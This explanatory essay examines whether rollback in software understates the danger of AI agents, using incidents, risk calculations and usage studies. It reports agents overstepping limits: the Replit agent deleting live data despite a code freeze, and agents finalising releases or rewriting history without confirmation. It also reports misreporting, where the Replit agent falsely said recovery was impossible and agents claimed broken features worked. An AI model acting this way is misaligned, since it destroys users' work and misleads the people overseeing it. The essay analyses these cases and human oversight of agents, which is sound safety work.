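# Whether Software, Where Damage Can Often Be Undone, Gives Misleading Evidence About the Danger of AI Agents

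## What rollback is and why it complicates the evidence

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, call online services and send messages. Much of this work is on software, where people can often repair a mistake by rollback, which means returning a system to a recorded earlier state. Nobody can roll back a payment that the recipient has already spent, or a machine's collision with a person. The outcomes of agents' mistakes so far therefore come largely from work where mistakes are easy to repair. We don't know how far judgements based on those outcomes apply to agents that move money or control machines.

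### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent of Replit, a platform where users build applications by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without explicit permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and deleted the live data, which covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025). heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, but that explanation is generated text and poor evidence of why the command ran.

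The agent then said that recovery was impossible because rollback did not cover databases and every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, as he wrote in a post included in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* treats the affair as overblown. The "production" database belonged to a hastily built pet project, Replit's quick-start guide plainly described a rollback that includes database changes, and Lemkin had trusted a chatbot over the manual. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable but pointed to backups and a one-click restore.

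On the other reading, the agent did everything needed to cause a serious loss, and the loss was avoided for reasons unrelated to the agent. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, takes this view in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, writing that the agent's false statement about rollback "nearly prevented data recovery". Timing also mattered. According to Neon, the company whose databases Replit uses, Replit extended its one-click history from code to databases in May 2025, two months before the deletion. Neon typically kept that history for up to seven days, so a user who believed the agent and waited two weeks might have found nothing left to restore.

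Replit built rollback with agents' mistakes in mind, so calling it luck is too strong. Luck better describes Lemkin's decision to disregard the agent's advice, and perhaps Replit's use, at the time, of a single database for development and live customers. That flaw let the agent reach live data, but it may also have let rollback restore that data, because Replit promised rollback for the development environment in its quick-start guide.

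A second case from the same month ended worse. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* how Google's Gemini command-line agent failed to create a folder, carried on as if it had succeeded, and moved a user's files one by one to a place that did not exist. The files were lost, and the agent could not recover them. The user has since deleted his account of the incident, so the case now rests on second-hand reports. Both agents acted on false assumptions about the system, but only the first system held an earlier state that the user could recover.

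A destructive action is an unwanted agent action that damages something, whether or not anyone later repairs the damage. Lasting loss is the damage that remains after every attempt at recovery. The Replit case combined a large destructive action with a small lasting loss, and observers have recorded it both ways. An AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), reports "permanent data loss", while a table by the security vendor Adversa AI lists the same data as recovered. Some loss remained even after the recovery. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble", which would compensate him for harm that restoring the data did not repair.

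### How systems return to an earlier state

Most recovery relies on four tools. The first, version control, saves successive versions of a project's files, so that a programmer can compare any two and go back to the older one. Git is the standard program for this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that has Git record all the project's files at every step that changes any of them. OpenDev's undo command compares the current files with the recorded ones and restores whatever differs. OpenDev also keeps a simpler undo log, which covers only the file changes it makes through its own tools.

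A snapshot captures a whole system at one moment. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* compares the company's snapshots to save points in a video game. They include files, settings, the conversation with the agent and the database. A backup is a separate full copy that survives if the original is lost. Point-in-time restore uses a continuous record of changes to return a database to any second within a set period. Replit's *Data recovery* lists the current default period as seven days.

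Each tool works only if somebody set it up beforehand, and only for a limited time. Restoring also has drawbacks. Replit's restore replaces the live data with the old data, and a user who goes back too far cannot use the same tool to return to a later version. Replit has since separated the two databases, so its checkpoint rollback no longer changes live data, which users must restore through a different procedure.

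### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Whether an agent's mistake causes a lasting loss depends on the kind of action it was. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by whether a second action can undo or make up for them. An action is reversible if a second action can return the world exactly to its earlier state. It is compensable if no second action can do that but one can bring the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no second action can do either, or if doing so would take too many resources. Reading a file or searching the web changes nothing and needs no undoing. The scheme comes from 1980s database research on "sagas", long transactions in which each step is paired with another that offsets it if the whole transaction fails.

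Some of the examples below come from Zhai and colleagues; the others are ordinary illustrations.

| Kind of action | Software | Finance | Physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Creating a file, then deleting it | Moving money between one owner's two accounts, then moving it back | Swinging a robot arm through empty space, then back |
| Compensable | Sending a wrong email, then a correction | Charging a card, then refunding it | Cutting a part to the wrong size, then making another |
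| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Settling a payment with a recipient who will not return it | Injuring a person |

From these definitions, Zhai and colleagues conclude that what it takes to undo a change depends on the available actions, not on the agent's skill, since even a better planner cannot unsend an email. They also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. The ratio is easy to compute before an agent starts, but it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine such tools and one for wiring money scores 0.9 even if it only wires money.

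The table's classifications are not fixed, since a deletion can be undone if a recoverable copy exists. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, lists deleting data among irreversible actions, next to financial transactions and sent messages. Lemkin's deleted data, however, was recovered. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (tianpan.co, 2026) makes the general point that reversibility is a property of the system in which an action takes effect, so a more intelligent model still needs to be told which of its tools allow an undo.

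Some of what an agent does at a computer also can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, labelled 536 tools that agents can call on a five-step scale from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, they marked 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible, so most don't fit the picture of a programmer reverting a file. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and they don't show how often agents call each tool. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 labels, again with AI help, he kept 75, and where he disagreed he nearly always judged the tool harder to undo.

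### Three conditions for exact restoration

The most useful part of Waghmare and Sufi's paper is its test for when a restore is exact. They require three things:

1. Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor whose mistake it was already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
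3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of everything an agent did may meet only the first condition. Similarly, a bank's ledger records exactly where the money went, but the sender still cannot take it back alone.

In the Replit case, the history held the old data, and Lemkin could start the rollback himself. It is unclear from the press accounts whether any outsider relied on the database while it was empty, though that seems unlikely for a prototype. Recovery also requires the person in charge to know that a way back exists and to try it in time. The three conditions leave out this requirement, which was nearly unmet here. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Waghmare and Sufi come close to stating the requirement in their conclusion, where they ask for a verified recovery path as well as a recorded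 state.

The researchers also ask that rollback protect work done after the agent's changes, and their experiments show why. In one set, an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed it, and the researchers restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A more careful method merged the two sets of changes. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, it stopped without choosing between them. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added, although the database then looked just as it had at the start. These cases show that returning a system exactly to its earlier state can still lose data, but the researchers built them to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how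 often this happens in ordinary use.

In ordinary software work, people most often overlook the third condition, because a programmer who edits files on her own machine meets it without thinking about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and that cancelling an agent's tool call does not remove data the call has already copied. Once those files are public, or the agent can send email, a perfect restore of the files may leave most of the harm in place.

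### What mild outcomes might mean

Some people argue that mild outcomes in software make AI agents look safer than they are. In their account, when an agent takes a destructive action and the infrastructure absorbs the damage, observers see mainly the mild result. After enough such episodes, they trust the agent more than its conduct warrants and give it work where nothing will absorb the next mistake. The Substack writer miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, grants that the current situation is tolerable for most uses, because the work is low-stakes and people are still closely involved, but calls it a bad foundation for more capable agents. Adversa AI says that users of coding agents grow confident after weeks without a major failure, and that this confidence makes the eventual failure damaging. Adversa sells protection against such failures, so its claim needs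 independent evidence. tianpan.co argues that agents themselves learn to plan in settings where almost everything is reversible, especially code, and carry the assumption of reversibility into other settings.

On the opposing view, the same incidents are an early and valid warning. The Replit agent overrode an explicit instruction, acted without permission and then misinformed its user about how to recover the data. These faults had little to do with databases, and each would matter at least as much in an agent with access to a bank account. Because the data was recovered, the public learned of the faults with little harm done. Despite the recovery, Matthew Flug, an analyst at the research firm IDC, called the incident "a serious wake-up call" in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. However, Lemkin was a well-known investor who posted about his experiment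 every day, and an analyst would be unlikely to comment on a deletion and recovery that nobody had publicized.

The two camps agree that the destructive action is what to watch. They disagree about two questions of fact: whether people still watch it once the damage has been undone, and whether an agent that misbehaves in a code base would misbehave to a similar degree elsewhere.

A related view is that software is a good place to make mistakes because they can often be undone. Replit's documentation recommends checkpoints for "fearless experimentation", and Neon recommends testing agents on copies of real data for the same reason. Both companies sell these safeguards, but Lemkin, who had more cause to complain, also told Fortune that the episode was one of the "good, important steps on a journey". Within 72 hours of the incident, by SaaStr's account, Masad had announced separate databases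 for development and live use, better restore functions and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Whether such lessons help outside software depends on what they are. Separating databases protects only databases, while an agent that reliably obeyed a freeze would be safer anywhere. SaaStr thought the new planning mode still fell short of enforcing a freeze.

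## How much recovery can distort an estimate of danger

People who judge agents by the damage left after recovery could badly misjudge a domain where recovery is harder. A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose agents take N actions and a fraction d of them are destructive. The recovery share, r, is the fraction of destructive actions whose damage people fully undo. Then

lasting losses = N × d × (1 − r)

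where "lasting losses" means the number of destructive actions that leave some damage behind, whatever its size.

Suppose AI agents take a million actions in software and a million in another domain, such as payments, and 1 in every 10,000 actions is destructive in both. The recovery shares in the table are hypothetical.

| | Software | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
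| Destructive actions | 100 | 100 |
| Recovery share | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Lasting losses | 5 | 80 |

Suppose agents take 100 destructive actions in software, 5 of which cause lasting losses, and 100 in payments, 80 of which do. Someone who counts only the lasting losses in software would expect about 5 in payments and underestimate the danger 16-fold. If they counted destructive actions instead, they would correctly expect 100 in payments. They would still need the recovery share for payments to predict the 80 lasting losses, but even without it they would expect no more than 100.

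A count of lasting losses is accurate for software itself and misleads only when applied to a domain with a different recovery share. The size of the error is (1 − r) in the new domain divided by (1 − r) in software, here 0.80 divided by 0.05, or 16. The rate of destructive actions cancels out. When the recovery share in software is high, small differences in it change the error a great deal. The underestimate would be 80-fold if people in software recovered from 99% of destructive actions, and 8-fold if they recovered from 90%. If recovery were easier in the new domain than in software, counting lasting losses would exaggerate the danger.

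### If agents err more or less often elsewhere

The example assumes that agents take destructive actions equally often in both domains, which may be false. The transfer factor, k, is the rate of destructive actions in the new domain divided by the rate in software. For the new domain the formula becomes

lasting losses = N × k × d × (1 − r)

with that domain's own recovery share. In the example, payments produce 16k times as many lasting losses as software. If k is 1/16, agents take about 6 destructive actions in payments, 5 of them leave a lasting loss, and the underestimate disappears.

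In that case the person who counted destructive actions does worse. He expects 100 destructive actions and 80 lasting losses in payments, and both forecasts are 16 times too high. His method removes the distortion from recovery, but he still has to guess k. If k is 2, both people underestimate the lasting losses, he by a factor of 2 and she by a factor of 32.

Safeguards could lower k without making the agent less prone to error, because k reflects only the destructive actions that get through. A person may refuse to approve a harmful payment, or a spending limit may block it. An interlock, such as a device that stops a machine from moving while a guard door is open, can prevent an accident even if the agent gives the wrong command.

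But agents in software also work under safeguards, so only protection beyond what software already has lowers k. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, estimated that 80% of agents' tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approvals. Nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering. If a payment system had the same approvals as a typical code base, those approvals would lower k very little.

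*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. If operators followed that advice, k would be lowest where recovery is hardest, and the two effects would partly offset each other. In the example, they would offset each other fully only if the extra safeguards stopped 15 of every 16 destructive actions that would have gone through in software.

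Waghmare and Sufi examined 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find where a rule would have paused the agent for approval. The rule covered actions that are hard to undo or could leak data. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused the agent at that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 additional cases depended on treating web retrieval as a way for data to leak. The rule would also have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. The study cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests, so these counts are upper limits on how many of the 29 attacks approvals would have stopped.

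Poor feedback and unfamiliar tasks could both raise k. A coding agent that makes a mistake often gets an error message or a failed test within seconds. A payment to the wrong account may look successful to the agent, which can then repeat the mistake until somebody checks the payments. Developers have also had less chance to learn from agents' mistakes outside software. In Anthropic's sample, no other domain accounted for more than a few percent of tool calls.

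### How engineers reuse a safety record

Safety engineers already have to decide how much a good record in one setting should count in another. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain that a product with a service history needs a separate argument when it moves to an environment it was not designed for. They cite a European standard, EN 50129, which recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for its two highest safety levels, with even minor changes documented. It would be hard to build up such a record for an agent whose underlying model changes every few months.

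*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence from one setting can count in another. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through a city's winter without failure and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief and a few others, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones.

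The benefit of more winter driving also levels off, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether winter results apply in summer. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. Moving from winter to summer is a favourable case, because the car and the roads stay the same and dangerous conditions become rarer. An assessor who moves an agent from code to payments would have much less reason to be 90% confident that k is at most 1.

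If the main difference between two settings is how often each task comes up, testers can correct for it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, weight each failure in testing by how much more common its task will be in real use. This works only if testers know that ratio and it has an upper limit. If an agent never paid an invoice during testing, weighting its coding failures can't show how often it will pay the wrong one.

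Tests for dangerous abilities depend on a similar assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that break a harmful task into steps and test an agent on each one separately. To draw conclusions about real use, the evaluator must assume that the agent's chance of success at each step is no higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The paper calls this the transport assumption and points out that the evaluation itself does not test it.

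### Rare losses can still be the worst

The formula counts lasting losses regardless of size. Suppose software agents cause 80 lasting losses of $1,000 each, while payment agents cause 5 of $1 million each. The payment agents cause one-sixteenth as many lasting losses but more than 60 times as much damage. A spending limit may help mainly by capping each loss, even if the number of wrong payments hardly changes.

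Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity for a similar reason. An action that someone can compensate for may still cause serious harm, take up time or affect people before the compensation arrives. If a hospital restores deleted records after a day, for example, patients may already have missed treatment. A recovery share based only on the data would count this as a full recovery. The formula also simplifies in the opposite direction by counting a refund minus a small fee as one lasting loss, the same as losing the whole payment.

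A domain with few lasting losses also gives a poor estimate of their average size, because one very large loss can outweigh all the others. If the five payment losses had been $1,000 each and a sixth had been $10 million, the sixth would have raised the average from $1,000 to about $1.7 million.

### What a clean record can prove

When there are no serious losses to count, statisticians often use the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n exposures, meaning occasions on which it could have happened, a 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n.

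The 3/n rule assumes that exposures are independent and that each carries the same probability p of the event. The probability of no event in n exposures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%.

Doctors use the rule when a treatment has caused no known harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk patients to beds without heart monitors. None comes to harm, but the risk could still be as high as 3%.

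For agents, the hard part is choosing the right n. Suppose agents have taken 1,000,000 actions without causing an irreversible disaster. Counting every action gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000,000, or about 1 disaster in 333,000 actions. But a file edit that someone can easily undo could not have caused such a disaster. If only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated from its usage data, then n is only 8,000 and the upper bound is 3 in 8,000, or about 1 disaster in 2,700 irreversible actions.

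Both bounds are calculated correctly, but the bound of 1 in 333,000 applies only to future actions with the same mix of harmless and irreversible steps. It does not hold for an agent whose every action is a final payment. Over 10,000 such payments, it implies at most 0.03 expected disasters, while the bound based on irreversible actions allows almost 4. To show with the rule of three that disasters occur in fewer than 1 in 333,000 irreversible actions, agents would need to complete a million of them without a disaster. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, that would take 125 million actions in total.

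Even 8,000 may be too high a value for n. If only one irreversible action in ten could have caused a disaster, because most of the others were routine emails, n would be 800 and the bound about 1 in 270. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to smaller groups, such as patients of a particular age or gender, whose risk might be higher than the bound for all patients suggests.

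The exposures may also be too similar to count separately. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses the possibility that a system has run without failure only because it happened to receive a series of easy inputs. If the 8,000 irreversible actions came from 80 automated routines that each repeated one step 100 times, n might be closer to 80, and the bound would be nearly 4%. The bound also assumes that someone looked for the harm. For medical studies that report no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were.

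One disaster in every 2,700 irreversible actions is a worst-case rate, and the actual rate may be lower. Quigley and colleagues object to using 3/n for this reason and propose 2/(5n) as a better single estimate when no event has occurred in n exposures. For 8,000 exposures, their formula gives 1 in 20,000. They also warn that combining several upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic than intended. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, similarly object that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later decision calculations, and they recommend using all the available information about the risk. Multiplying a worst-case rate by a worst-case loss would therefore be a poor way to decide whether to use a payment agent.

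Each failure substantially increases the number of trials needed to certify a low failure rate. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), certifying with 90% confidence that a learned control program fails in at most 5% of trials takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. New kinds of failure can also appear after a record without known failures. Applying their method to recorded sessions of coding agents, Li and colleagues needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a kind of failure they had not yet seen.

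When harm takes several steps, what a clean record shows about the danger also depends on whether the agent keeps its partial progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. They ask how many attempts at single steps the agent could make while its chance of completing the task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed. Restoring a computer system after each failure might come close to the first case, but it would not undo the agent's progress if the agent had already obtained a password or moved money out of an account.

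Aviation regulators can act on a limited record by approving aircraft in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that about 1,000 test flights cannot establish that an aircraft type will fly safely for its whole life, which may include hundreds of millions of flights. Regulators can instead ask for enough confidence to cover the first six months with a small fleet, then use that experience to support the next six months with a larger one. Operators could expand agents' access to irreversible actions in similar stages. But the aviation argument also relies on evidence from the design process that the software may have no faults, and the deletions by the Replit and Gemini agents make that hard to assume for AI agents.

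### Which counts recovery distorts

Recovery may change how many destructive actions people report without changing how many the agents take. In the original example, agents take 100 destructive actions in each domain. If people reported every lasting loss but only one in ten of the destructive actions that they fully repaired, they would report about 15 incidents in software and 82 in payments. An analyst who took these for complete counts would conclude that k is between 5 and 6, although it is 1.

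| What people count in software | Effect of recovery | What they still need to predict lasting losses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting losses | Too low a forecast if recovery is harder elsewhere | Both recovery shares and k |
| All destructive actions, including repaired ones | None | k and the new domain's recovery share |
| Reported incidents | Too low a count if people report repaired damage less often | The share of incidents reported, k and the new domain's recovery share |
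| Actions without an irreversible disaster | Too low a bound if reversible actions count as exposures | The number of actions that could have caused one, and k |

Comparing two domains also requires the average size of a lasting loss in each. Payment agents do more lasting damage per action than software agents if, using each domain's own r, k × (1 − r) × average loss in payments is greater than (1 − r) × average loss in software. With the recovery shares from the example and a k of 1/16, the two domains are equally dangerous only if their average losses are equal.

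## What logs of everyday agent use show

To judge how dangerous agents are, researchers need to know what agents do when nothing goes wrong, because those actions also count as opportunities for harm. Incident reports leave these actions out, but companies that run the models can count them. Anthropic did so in a February 2026 study, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which outside developers run Claude in their own products. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

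Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Of all the calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. If these figures are roughly right, agents' mistakes have been mild partly because few of their actions could do lasting harm.

### How Claude labelled the calls

Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they had Claude label the calls. Claude read each call together with the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and it could answer that there was too little context to tell. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. One difficulty is that a conversation may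 contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating or analysing it.

Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds on involvement within the conversations. A customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Claude could not see it. The label for irreversible actions has a similar weakness, because whether anyone can undo a deletion depends on backups that the conversation may not mention.

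Sampling single calls also gives more weight to jobs that take many calls, and Anthropic acknowledges that this over-represents software engineering. A coding agent may edit files and rerun tests a hundred times to fix one bug, while a customer service agent may need four calls to issue a refund. If coding jobs take ten times as many calls as other jobs and account for half of all calls, they make up about 9% of jobs. Anthropic cannot calculate the real figure because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

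For the same reason, the researchers could not follow how one call led to another, and a chain of reversible calls can have an irreversible result. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder and then makes the folder public. Each step looks reversible, because another call could delete the copy or make the folder private again, but neither would undo the leak once a stranger has downloaded the list. Delay can also make damage irreversible. If an agent writes a small error into a database every day, a seven-day history is enough to repair each error when it is caught within the week, but not if nobody notices for a month.

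The chance of an irreversible call is also higher over a whole job than for a single call. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers' emails, so many jobs would include none.

### Trading, laboratory chemicals and averages

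Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score measures how far the agent appeared to act without explicit human instructions. The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each cluster.

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
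|---|---|---|
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The trading cluster has a lower risk score than the bug fixes, even though a developer can often withdraw a bad fix and a trader can only offset a bad trade at whatever the price is by then. The scores don't measure reversibility. Claude assigned them by general judgement, without fixed criteria, and Anthropic regards them as useful mainly for comparing actions with each other. Anthropic also could not tell whether any of the trades went through, and some of the other actions may have been simulations. The laboratory cluster's low autonomy score suggests that people were giving those agents explicit instructions.

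Anthropic warns that its reassuring averages can hide risky deployments. If the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible all came from a domain with 2% of the traffic, 40% of that domain's calls would be irreversible. Anthropic's system also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use at a single company would not appear in the results.

### How much agent work involves money or machines

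Evidence from beyond one company also suggests that agents are used mostly for software. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein also used a standard classification of occupations to compare the share of computing and mathematical work across several sources.

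| Source | What it counts | Share for computing and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity | Queries | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's API | Usage | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | Text processed | 58.0% |
| Public agent tools | Downloads | 92.0% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in what was measured. A download shows that somebody installed a tool, but not whether an agent used it, and developers are probably more likely than other people to install tools just to try them. On Smithery, a registry that counts uses, IT tools accounted for 80% of them.

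Finance appears much more prominent in counts of deployments than in counts of calls. In a survey that Stein cites, with 69 responses on this point, practitioners reported using agents for finance and banking almost as often as for technology (44% against 48%). In Anthropic's sample, finance made up no more than a few percent of calls. The results are compatible because the survey counts each deployment once, however many calls it makes.

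Some agents at financial firms draft documents or write code rather than move money. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that agents at the bank DBS draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. At the payments company Stripe, people review and accept more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week. A usage log would probably list Stripe's agent work as software engineering, although a bug in the code could affect payments.

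The evidence is clearer that agents' work is changing. Stein estimates that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them are for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein rates stakes by how much decisions in the matching occupation affect other people, so the rating does not show whether an action can be undone. He also warns that many agents run on the same models, so one faulty update could cause failures in many places at once. Such failures would violate the rule of three's assumption that failures are independent.

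The share of agent work that controls physical machines remains unclear. Stein's classification includes tools for robotic arms and laboratory equipment, but a list of available tools does not show how often agents use them. Anthropic has also analysed a newer set of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, running to April 2026, but these come from its coding agent and cannot establish that share for agents in general.

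### Complacency or better supervision

For its February study, Anthropic also used logs from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Counting each stretch of work before Claude stops as one turn, users with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.

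The first trend could reflect complacency, if users have stopped checking because a series of mistakes proved harmless or repairable. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence for Anthropic's view. New users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing, so experienced users may be making the same objections by interrupting. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

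The rise in auto-approval doesn't show that users became complacent either. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Users may also have had good reason to trust the agent more. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

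Approval settings also don't reflect much of what developers do to supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result. A user who turns off approvals may still do all four. But the developers in that study felt they had little control over how an agent worked, even when they had set limits in advance.

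Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether people check agents' work. It reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted. The gap suggests that people examine plans more closely than single commands, though it does not prove carelessness, since most of the actions were probably safe.

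An experiment in the same article tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results to promote an automated check that replaces most approval requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

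Manual approval also failed to prevent some serious harmful actions in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The sample contained only flagged sessions, so it does not show how common such actions are in ordinary use.

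These results suggest that people become complacent when they approve actions one by one. They also imply that experienced users lose little protection by giving up such approvals, which makes Anthropic's account of the trend more plausible. Neither analysis measured whether experienced users interrupt when it matters. Even if programmers supervise agents well this way, the method may not work in other fields. As Anthropic notes, software is easy to test and review, but checking an agent's work in some fields may take as much expertise as doing it.

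Later logs may be weaker evidence of users' trust. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so users who let the agent run may simply have left the setting alone.

### What developers objected to

Approval settings show how people supervise agents but not what the agents get wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for such episodes and checked each one against quoted evidence, which reduced 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

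In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. For example, an agent might say that a feature worked, and the developer would later find that it did not. In another 1,372 episodes, or 8.5%, the agent damaged code or some other part of a system. GPT-5.4 labelled 1,361 of these as easily reversed and 11 as hard to reverse.

In most of the 11 severe cases, agents exceeded their authority. One agent changed the configuration of a sign-in service, which destroyed user data, according to the developer. It then made further changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. Others finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

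The percentages that Tang and colleagues report make it possible to work out where the damage fell.

| Where the damage fell | Easily reversed | Hard to reverse | Share hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code the agent was working on | 1,039 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Other project files and version history | 250 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Settings and installed programs | 28 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Outside systems, such as live services | 44 | 5 | 10.2% |

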